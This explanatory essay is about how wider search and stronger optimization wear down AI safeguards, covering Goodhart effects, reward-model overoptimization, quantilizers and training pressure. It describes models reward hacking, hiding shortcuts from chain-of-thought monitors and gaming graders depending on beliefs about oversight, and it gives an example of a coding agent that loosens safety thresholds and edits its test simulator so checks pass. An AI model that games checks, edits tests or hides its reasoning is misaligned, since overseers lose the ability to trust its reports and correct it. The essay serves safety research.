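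The two approaches can also work together, as on Boeing's 747-8F freighter, a derivative of the 747-400F. In flight tests, the 747-8F showed a self-excited oscillation that neither grew nor completely died away. Boeing added a system that moves the outer ailerons to reduce the oscillation without eliminating it. One commenter objected that this solved a safety problem by adding more risk. In the Federal Register (2011), the FAA approved the system on the condition that the oscillation must not endanger the aircraft even when the system is switched off or broken. It was not prepared to approve a system that held back growing, destructive flutter. By the same standard, a developer could rely on a filter that a later model may outgrow only if that model would do no serious harm without it.

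## How a wider search uses up a fixed margin

How soon a later AI system can get past a safeguard depends on how much further it searches and how rare the options are that would defeat the safeguard. Nobody can measure either quantity well for a real system, but a simplified model shows how they combine and how much extra margin a designer needs when the search widens.

### One draw and the best of many

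The core of the model comes from Garrabrant's short essay *Optimization Amplifies*. He draws random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. He puts the chance that a single number exceeds 4 at about 0.006%, but that figure also counts numbers below −4. The chance of exceeding 4 is half that, about 0.003%, or one in 32,000. But someone who draws enough numbers and keeps the largest will almost certainly end up with one above 4.

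The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the chance that one number exceeds 4. A single number stays below 4 with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent numbers all stay below it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest therefore exceeds 4 with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Numbers drawn | Chance that the largest exceeds 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

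If the table describes a safeguard, each number is the strain that one option would put on it, and 4 is the margin. Only the size of the search changes from row to row. The safeguard stays the same, and no single option becomes more dangerous.

Garrabrant also shows that a strong search is sensitive to tiny errors in what it is told to look for. Suppose two searchers choose from the same set of random numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. One has to pick the number furthest from 0.499, and the other the number furthest from 0.501. With ten numbers, they nearly always make the same choice, which may be near 0 or near 1. With very many, some numbers lie so close to 0 and others so close to 1 that the difference of 0.002 between 0.499 and 0.501 decides the outcome. The first searcher then picks a number near 1 and the second picks one near 0. For *n* numbers, the chance that they pick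 opposite ends is 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which is 2% for ten numbers, 18% for a hundred and 86% for a thousand. With ten thousand, the searchers agree about twice in a billion tries.

A designer who tested both targets on a weak searcher would reasonably conclude that the difference between them didn't matter. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization requires a mathematician's precision even from people who only want an approximately correct result. He adds that he is asking for the kind of understanding engineers have of steam engines and rockets, not for certainty that an AI will be safe, which he calls an impossibly high standard.

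### The price of restoring the margin

Suppose a designer wants the chance of failure to stay at 1% however many options the system searches. With *n* options, each can have only about a 0.01/*n* probability of exceeding the margin, because small probabilities nearly add up. The margin this requires depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its tail, which describes extreme values.

The normal distribution has a light tail, which means extreme values become rare very quickly. Heights follow this pattern, and nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Personal fortunes have a heavy tail, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average. For a simple heavy tail, suppose the chance of exceeding *m* is 1/*m*². Setting 1/*m*² equal to 0.01/*n* gives a margin of 10√*n*. The normal distribution has no formula this simple, but its margins are easy to look up.

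| Options searched | Margin needed, normal tail | Margin needed, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 316 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 6.7 | 316,000 |

Under the normal tail, going from a thousand options to a million requires about 30% more margin, and each further thousandfold increase adds a little less than the one before. An engineer could accommodate that growth, but under the heavy tail, every thousandfold increase multiplies the required margin by 32.

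If the designer leaves the margin unchanged, however, the shape of the tail makes no difference, because the failure rate per option stays the same while the number of options grows. A margin that fails 1% of the time against a thousand options will fail 10% of the time against ten thousand, 63% against a hundred thousand and almost always against a million. With a light tail, a small increase in the margin restores the original failure rate, but the designer still has to make that increase in time.

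These numbers rest on three modelling choices, and real systems depart from each of them.

This calculation assumes that the options are independent. A million drafts that differ by a word or two from the same essay are much closer to one option than to a million. If options come in groups of a thousand near-copies, a million of them count as a thousand. A search that learns as it goes can count for more options than it tries. The attacker who used the timing leak needed 120 messages to do what would have taken about a trillion random ones, so *n* is better understood as the number of random tries a search is equivalent to.

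Capability here means the number of options the system searches, *n*. No one knows how to convert a model's test scores into *n*. If each new model doubles *n*, a 1% failure rate becomes 2%, then 4%, then 8%, and the developer has several generations to notice. If each new model multiplies *n* by a thousand, the first successor uses up the whole margin.

The most important of the three premises is the pessimistic one, that the search favours flaws and picks the option that strains the safeguard most. A system that picked one of its million options at random would fail exactly as often as before. Most real searches fall between these two cases, because they select for a score that is partly related to those flaws.

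### True value plus error

That in-between case has a standard description, in which an option's score on a proxy is its true value plus an error:

*U* = *V* + *X*.

*U* is the score, *V* is what the designer wants and *X* is whatever else raises the score. A system that keeps the highest *U* selects for both *V* and *X*. If the two are normal and independent, each contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance, so when their variances are equal, on average half of a high score is what the designer wants and half is error.

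| Options searched | Score of the winner | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The error grows as the search widens, which would be a problem for a safeguard that fails once *X* exceeds some limit. But the true value grows too, so a wider search still gives the designer more of what they want, though always less than the score.

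If the error has the heavy tail from before and the value is still normally distributed, a value of even 10 practically never occurs, while an error of 100 occurs once in 10,000 options. An option that scores 100 therefore almost certainly has an ordinary value and a very large error. With a thousand options, the winner typically scores about 40, and its true value is only about 0.1 better than average. With a million, the winner scores over a thousand and is hardly better than an option picked at random, so a modest search would have done more good than a huge one.

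Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail is heavy enough and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average across all options as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and is independent of the value, and the value has no upper limit, the average true value of options above the threshold rises without limit.

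When developers train a model to score well on a proxy, they often add a safeguard, which is to penalize the model for drifting far from the one they started with. They assume that the proxy is reliable near the starting point. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two models are to produce each output. For picking the best of *n* samples, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, using natural logarithms, or about 5.9 for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million.

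With a heavy-tailed error, this penalty can fail completely. Suppose the starting model produces an output with an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*², and training raises that probability to 10/*t*. The average score then rises by about 10 or more, because a fraction 10/*t* of outputs now gain at least *t* points from error. The KL divergence is about 0.08 for *t* = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for *t* = 1,000,000. The larger the errors, the less the model has to change to raise its score by this much, and it can do so without becoming any more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

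Whether catastrophic Goodhart happens depends on the errors that real training signals make. The researchers examined two reward models, networks that score answers by predicting what people would prefer. One had 1.4 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the other 7 billion. The larger model's scores on chatbot-written text looked approximately normally distributed, while its scores on random strings were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings that it scored highly. They found that using the best of these 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of over 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart.

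The result is reassuring about those models, but the researchers' guarantees for light tails assume that error and value are independent, which they think is probably false in practice. They also warn that heavy tails are common in the world, so future reward signals may have them. A reward based on money earned would be an obvious candidate. A developer can remove the problem by capping the reward, since a bounded score has no tail.

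Later work has dropped the assumption that error and value are independent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three regimes: benign, where more optimization keeps helping; weak, where it becomes useless; and strong, where it does harm. Heavier-tailed errors generally push a system towards the strong regime. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through a case where value and error depend on each other. In that case, among errors with very heavy tails, the true value fell faster when the tails were less heavy. The effect of optimization therefore depends on how error and value are linked as well as on how extreme the errors get.

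Testing a limited search can also fail to show that a wider one would give worse results. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated picking the best of up to 512 options under errors of different shapes. Under normal errors, the true value of the chosen option never turned down as the number of options grew. Under clearly heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell. Under errors with tails only slightly heavier than normal, it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies a fall at some larger number. A developer who stopped at 512 could not have told this last case from the normal one.

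### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any freak errors, because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources to divide among them. The AI's objective includes only some of the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the model requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers put revenue and engagement quality into the objective and leave out the other two.

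Suppose the system starts with a score of 1 on each of the two measured attributes and 7 on each of the two unmeasured ones, then shifts resources evenly from the unmeasured attributes to the measured ones.

| Each measured attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, because the system had been neglecting revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, every further gain in the proxy lowers the total. The last step barely raises the proxy but eliminates what is left of diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the optimization converges, it leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy at its minimum.

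In the table that minimum is zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. The two authors also show that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, any incomplete objective eventually brings the total below any given level, provided that nobody can push an attribute to an extreme and still keep the total high. That condition holds where returns diminish. It would fail if advertising revenue could compensate for lost well-being at a fixed rate forever.

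Capability here means how far the system has got with its objective, so a system too weak to get past the midpoint is beneficial. The paper analyses a remedy, which is to let people change the objective at regular intervals. A designer who reviewed the objective at the midpoint and added the neglected attributes would keep the 20.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to put into an objective to make it safe for an arbitrarily capable system, when the objective depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that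 the tests still pass. An incompetent agent would not have got these changes accepted.

Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits, which is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is the number of safe outcomes the objective has to identify before the agent is likely to find one it can bring about. For the coding agent, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the second factor might be in the millions or billions, so the minimum would be far more than any designer could supply.

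The estimate depends heavily on the first factor. If an arbitrary objective produced outcomes worth 0.001 on average and the safety threshold were 0.5, the first factor would be only about 4 bits. Multiplying that by a billion gives half a gigabyte, an ordinary amount of training data. The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of similar outcomes and expect the difficulty to remain, but a reward model that learned a general idea such as "don't disable safety equipment" would cover a great many outcomes using little information. The theorem doesn't show whether real models learn such ideas well enough, which is an empirical question. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimization does better than none, even with an objective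 containing very little information.

### Measurements on reward models

Experiments on language models show a similar rise and fall. In the best-known ones, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model can be optimized against before it stops being useful. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments of pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and checked the results with the large "gold" model.

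They used two methods of optimization. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes how fast the true quality improves at the start, and β how fast the proxy becomes less reliable. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. But *d* grows very slowly with *n*. If the peak came at a thousand answers, the formula would predict that the gains disappear at about 50 billion. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000.

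If the error had been purely normal, there would have been no fall, only a fixed split between value and error. Gao and colleagues therefore think most of the fall comes from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and then reward absurdly long ones. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, held up better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy of any size learned almost nothing.

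Gao and colleagues' most relevant finding for the growing-load argument comes from optimizing two models, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger model gained less from the training because it started out better, but it did not overoptimize the proxy any sooner. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. In this experiment the pressure came from the training procedure, and a more capable model did not add to it. That counts against treating capability as the number of options searched, at least for models like these. The researchers warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas might break down for models that could.

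Two sizes are limited evidence, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys other experiments on size and capability whose results point in both directions. In one set, more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward more, getting a higher proxy score and a lower true one. In another, a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. This second comparison used methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

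*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, against judges that are themselves language models. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger models did better throughout. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest peak, but it peaked at about step 130 of training and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. This pattern would be expected if a stronger model finds the judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment does not establish that as the cause. Training all four for the same number of steps would have taken the most capable model furthest past its best point.

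How much pressure a proxy can take also depends on how much its designers have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among independent normal values, guided by comparisons between pairs, which is close to the model this section began with. They prove that the achievable improvement grows like

√min(log *M*, *K*),

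where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimization has nothing left to work with and risks harming the result.

They tested the dependence on *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the results closely, even when about a third of the labels were wrong. The curve changes slowly, since 500 times as much data raised √log *M* by only 40%.

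The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much more data a wider search needs. For best-of-*n*, *K* is about log *n*, so keeping *K* below log *M* means *n* can grow no faster than *M*. A search a thousand times as wide needs at least a thousand times as many comparisons. The margin in this case is information about what people want. A developer can add to it, but has to collect it about as fast as the search expands to keep up.

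### A bound that does not depend on the search

All these margins shrink because the system is free to choose any option it finds, however unusual. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed removing that freedom with the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing an objective.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of actions, such as those a careful person might take, each weighted by how likely that person is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random according to the weights. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the trusted set.

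The safety guarantee takes two steps. Write *D*(*a*) for the probability of an action *a* in the trusted set and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding all but a fraction *q* of the set and rescaling what is left multiplies the surviving probabilities by 1/*q*, so for every action

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

If each action has an expected harm *h*(*a*) that is never negative, then adding up over all actions gives

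total expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × total expected harm of the trusted set.

Suppose that a careful person's actions lead to a disaster one time in a million, and that *q* = 0.01. The quantilizer picks from the top 1% of those actions, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, and the risk of disaster is at most one in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. The bound holds for any ranking of the actions, so it doesn't depend on how capable the system is, and it holds even if the system's objective is badly wrong.

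A maximizer that drew a million actions from the same trusted set would have a 63% chance of finding at least one disastrous action, and if its objective happened to favour such actions, it would choose one. If it drew only a hundred, the risk would be at most one in 10,000, the same limit as for the quantilizer. In effect, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 never searches more widely than a hundred options. It also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty, because it limits how much more likely each action can become. The loophole makes a few rare outputs far more likely (10 million times, when *t* is a million) while barely changing the average drift.

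The limit applies to good actions as well. If a careful person would think of a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will choose it at most one time in 10 million. If the value of actions follows a normal distribution, an average pick from the top 1% is 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical action, while the best of a million is on average 4.9 better. For many jobs, 2.7 would be enough, but people want very capable AI largely for ideas they would not have had themselves, and there a quantilizer loses most of the benefit. A developer can get more from it by lowering *q*, but going from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound on the risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

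The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted set is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares sampling from that set to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple, and asks how anyone would know how much of the heap is rotten. If careful people caused a disaster one time in a thousand rather than one in a million, the bound for *q* = 0.01 would be 10%, and a designer who had never seen the disaster might not know which rate was correct.

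The guarantee also assumes that harm is never negative, meaning that actions can turn out worse than their score but not better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee survives if actions can be better than their score by a limited amount. If the hidden part of their value has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers, with *q* as low as 0.01, on three simple games whose stated objectives were deliberately misleading. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three, but did clearly better than plain imitation on only one, a hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the one game for which the theory offered a guarantee.

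Quantilizers have a more serious weakness when they make repeated decisions. A quantilizer that makes a thousand decisions, each with a risk of disaster of up to one in 10,000, may have a nearly 10% chance of causing one. The risk is greater if the decisions build on one another. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps, each of which careful people take 1% of the time for innocent reasons. They would take all five by chance once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer that chooses one step at a time from its top 1% of actions may take all five, because the harmful action may make up that entire 1% at each step. Designers can avoid this by applying the method to entire plans, but they then need a trusted set of entire plans, which is much harder to obtain. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

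It is also unclear whether a quantilizer would remain one. A system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer for the task. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would avoid this as long as such delegation was bizarre by the standards of its trusted set. *Embedded Agency* is less hopeful, since a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. The bound covers only the quantilizer's own actions, so if it starts an unrestricted successor, the successor's search can be as wide as its capability allows.

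## Pressure on safeguards without hostile intent

A quantilizer limits how far an AI's search can reach, but designers need such a limit only if something in the system favours options that defeat its safeguards. A hostile AI would favour them, but writers on AI safety have proposed four ways in which an AI that wishes nobody harm could come to favour them too. Its planner may find plans that exploit errors in its own judgement, its training may reinforce flaws along with good work, its growing knowledge may expose mistakes in its designers' assumptions, and its ordinary goals may give it reasons to avoid shutdown.

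### Planners that find their own blind spots

In 2023, someone on an online forum asked where the pressure on an AI's safety properties would come from if nobody had built a malicious system. One answer was that it would come from the AI's own planner. The example was an agent made of three neural networks: a world model that predicts the results of an action, an action network that suggests actions likely to be good, and a value network that scores how good a predicted situation is. The agent combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the strongest Go programs also use. It tries a suggested action in the world model, then another suggested action after that, building a tree of possible futures. It scores the situations at the ends of the branches and takes the action with the best expected score.

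Suppose such an agent cleans offices, and its value network learned to score rooms by how they look. In training, every room that looked clean was clean, so the network never had to distinguish removed dirt from dirt under the carpet. Vacuuming a room scores 90. Sweeping the dirt under the carpet scores 92 because it leaves no tracks, so the planner will choose that plan as soon as it finds it, even though no part of the agent is aiming for a dirty office.

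A better planner is more likely to come across the plan. With five suggested actions at each step, there are about 10 million plans ten steps long and about 30 billion plans fifteen steps long. Real searches follow only the promising branches, but a deeper search still reaches more of the odd plans that the value network scores incorrectly. Another participant compared this to a tabletop game whose players discover that the rules let them mix bread, garlic and a weak healing potion into an enormous explosion. They ruin every battle the game master had planned, without any ill will toward the game master.

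Training may remove each exploit without removing the habit of looking for them. The person who proposed the example imagined an agent that finds a flaw in its value network about every 100 training steps. People mark the result as bad, and the value network learns the right score over the next 50 steps or so. Until then, training reinforces whatever part of the agent suggested trying something odd, and the later correction changes only the value network. A critic replied that training constantly reinforces the habit of doing the job properly, so the habit of trying odd things should steadily lose influence.

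In 2023, the same person thought language models were exempt because they had no planner. Developers have since trained them to work as agents over many steps. A planner can also sit outside the model, as with the simple procedure that kept Codex's fake compiler because it scored higher.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in a series of 2022 posts that the trouble comes from one kind of design, not from planning in general. He imagined a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he cares about. She could make him a "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, or an "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and who consults a mental model of her to find out what that is.

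At first both children study, and the mother relaxes. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her rates plans slightly higher if he spends time near the teacher. He studies a little less. When he is much cleverer, he examines his model of her in detail and finds that if he draws certain runes on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child is just as clever but has no reason to look for the runes, because drawing them is not hard work.

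Turner calls evaluation-child a grader-optimizer because he mainly wants a high output from some grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but he isn't a grader-optimizer, because what he wants is a good day. A grader-optimizer aims for a high rating, so its grader has to be right about every plan it can think of. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against a system of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter. He thought the problem was about as hard for a simple goal, such as making diamonds, as for a complicated one, which suggested that the design was at fault.

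Value-child's values can be much less precise. Turner treats a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in some situations. A person who likes candy may reach for it when he sees it, plan to buy some when he is hungry, and salivate when he hears the word. If he stopped salivating at the word, he would still like candy, and no part of him would try to exploit the gap, because his values direct his search for plans.

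Turner also sketched how such an agent might plan. It starts from doing nothing, thinks of five changes, adopts the first one it expects to bring more of what it values, and repeats this until it finds no improvement, so it never ranks all possible plans. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking also has a reason to avoid ranking them. One commenter explained that a naive planner considers only what would happen if it carried out a particular plan, while a reflective one also considers what would happen if it chose its plans by a particular method. The reflective planner can foresee that ranking every imaginable plan would lead it to choose one that fools it and brings less of what it wants, so it rejects the method. Turner compared this to a kind man who knows he becomes violently angry whenever he enters a particular vacation home, and so stays away from it.

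Turner thought value-child could still make mistakes. For example, a person who wants a gold-plated laptop may dwell on how the purchase would help the economy, which wins over the part of them that cares about other people. Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought the problem was larger, because people already plan in roughly the way Turner describes and still fall for cults and crazy ideologies. An AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might come across dangerous ideas at least as often as the society does. Turner answered that other people had usually crafted those ideas to win converts. Dai thought many of them came from honest attempts to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

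Rohin Shah, whom Pace had answered in 2019, agreed that an AI with good values would not have evaluation-child's problem, but asked how the mother would instil those values. She might get an "almost-value-child" who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in ever harder courses and his grades fall. Training an AI to make diamonds could go wrong in the same way. Its trainers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced them. Or they might reinforce the thought that a plan will make pretty, transparent rocks, because the diamonds in training always fit that description, and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

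Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect, since removing one influence out of many rarely changes what a person cares about. Shah answered that he was worried about a wrong influence that the trainers had put in by mistake, which would then direct the AI's planning, rather than about missing ones. He also thought Turner had set too high a standard for graders, because a grader needs to be right only about plans the AI can find. The grader's margin for error therefore shrinks if the AI improves and the grader does not. Shah's remedy was a grader that refuses any plan to make the AI much smarter without making the grader smarter too.

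The researcher Steven Byrnes described the problem from the programmer's side. A programmer who wants an AI to make diamonds means diamonds as he understands them. If he uses a grader, the AI pursues diamonds as the grader understands them, and if he instils a value, the AI pursues diamonds as it understands them itself. Either way, the AI may find an edge case where that understanding differs from the programmer's. Turner's value-child seems free of conflict only because the story leaves the programmer out. Byrnes added that the AI itself decides which plans count as tricks, so it could avoid everything it sees as self-deception and still adopt a plan that it considers a clever way to make diamonds but the programmer considers cheating.

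These replies are convincing about where the gap is, but Turner is probably right that its effects differ. A grader-optimizer seeks out any error that raises the rating. An AI with a slightly wrong value goes astray only where its idea of the goal differs from the designers' and the difference makes a plan look better. That might be rare, but not if the mistaken version of the goal is much easier to achieve. Quartz is far easier to obtain than diamond, so an AI that counts both as diamond will choose plans that produce quartz, and a more capable one will find them sooner.

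Current models show some of evaluation-child's interest in the grader. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success would earn points. A model that cared only about doing the user's task well would have little reason to consider the last two.

Quintin Pope doubted a more general idea behind all this, popularized by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if an objective leaves out something people care about, optimization tends to push that thing to an extreme, as happened to well-being in the model of the content recommender. Pope argued that this is a poor guide to deep learning. The parameters of a deep network mostly do not grow to extreme values, and in theory the average change in a parameter during training approaches zero as the network gets wider. He rightly considered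 this example mostly irrelevant, since Russell's variables are things in the world, not parameters of a network.

Pope's examples about behaviour are better. OpenAI trained GPT-3 very hard to predict text, but if someone asks GPT-3 to choose its own training material, it does not pick the most predictable text available. People's visual systems learn partly by reducing prediction errors, yet people don't spend their days in dark rooms, where nothing is hard to predict. So training a system hard for a score doesn't necessarily make it seek that score. These examples do not cover the tree-search agent, whose designers built it to seek a high score.

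### What training reinforces

A model that never plans can still acquire flaws, because training is a search. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, examines methods in which a helper model, such as a reward model, helps to train or check a main one. The risk that the main model exploits the helper depends on its ability and incentive to do so. FAR.AI roughly estimates that the incentive is high when the helper supplies the training signal, medium when the helper only audits the finished model, and low when the main model learns by imitating examples. The exploitation may come from an unintelligent process, such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time.

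Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

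Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common over the course of training. If actual shortcuts increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent.

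This can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose a model attempts a task in three ways. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.4 because many fail. A shortcut earns 1 if the reasoning doesn't mention it and 0.5 if it does, because mentioning it is penalized. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Honest attempts | Open shortcuts | Silent shortcuts |
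|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 3 | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| 5 | 24% | 17% | 59% |

The silent share of shortcuts grows from a tenth to nearly half in three rounds. Without the penalty, open and silent shortcuts would spread equally fast, so the silent share would stay at a tenth. This fits Google's comparison, in which mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run that hid the reasoning from the training signal.

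Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for changes of this kind. Let *s* be 1 for an attempt that shows some trait and 0 for one that does not, and let ω be the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that attempt. The change in the trait's share is then the covariance of the two, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

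Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection. In the first round of the table, a silent shortcut becomes 2.33 times as likely, so the covariance is 0.02 × (2.33 − 1), or about 2.7 percentage points. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the same attempts as whatever earns the reward, regardless of what the developers meant to reward.

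Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, not on whether it matched the suggestion. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test.

The formula also implies that training cannot spread a trait that no attempt shows, however well the trait would score. The pressure from training therefore depends partly on capability. If Anthropic had used Mythos 5.1's practice tasks to train the older models that missed the loopholes in them, training could not have reinforced the use of a loophole until a model stumbled on one.

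OpenAI had already found that the amount of pressure matters. *CoT Monitoring* describes using GPT-4o to read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of a stronger model, o3-mini, for signs of reward hacking. This could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, the agents became more capable and better aligned, as long as the optimization was light. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the work, recounts that the models learned to hide their intent under heavier optimization, which a developer who stopped early would not have seen.

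The main objection is that developers can repair a training signal. If a model exploits its reward model, the exploits appear in the answers that people review, people mark them down, and the reward model learns to do the same. After enough rounds, the reward model should be hard to exploit, and its initial weaknesses will have only caused delay. FAR.AI replies that the main model may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people as well. Silent shortcuts are harder for reviewers to catch because the model's reasoning no longer reveals them.

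Developers can also avoid creating the pressure. Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Avoiding this penalty does not stop the shortcuts, but it leaves them easier to see. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause.

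### Finding out which assumptions are false

The forum post *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* argues that safeguards can come under pressure without a planner or a faulty reward. It calls locks a misleading comparison for safeguards, because nobody breaks a safety assumption by force. Each safeguard rests on assumptions, for instance that the training data contain only good examples, or that tests will catch any bad tendency the model picks up. If all the assumptions are true, the system is safe. If one is false, a system whose basic task is to learn what is true and what is false becomes more likely to run into it as it improves. For example, if developers remove a dangerous subject from the training data, the gap may be enough of a hint for a clever model to work out what was there.

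The post presents this as true of every kind of AI, with or without goals. Turner's objection doesn't apply, because the claim doesn't depend on anyone building a planner that considers every possible plan.

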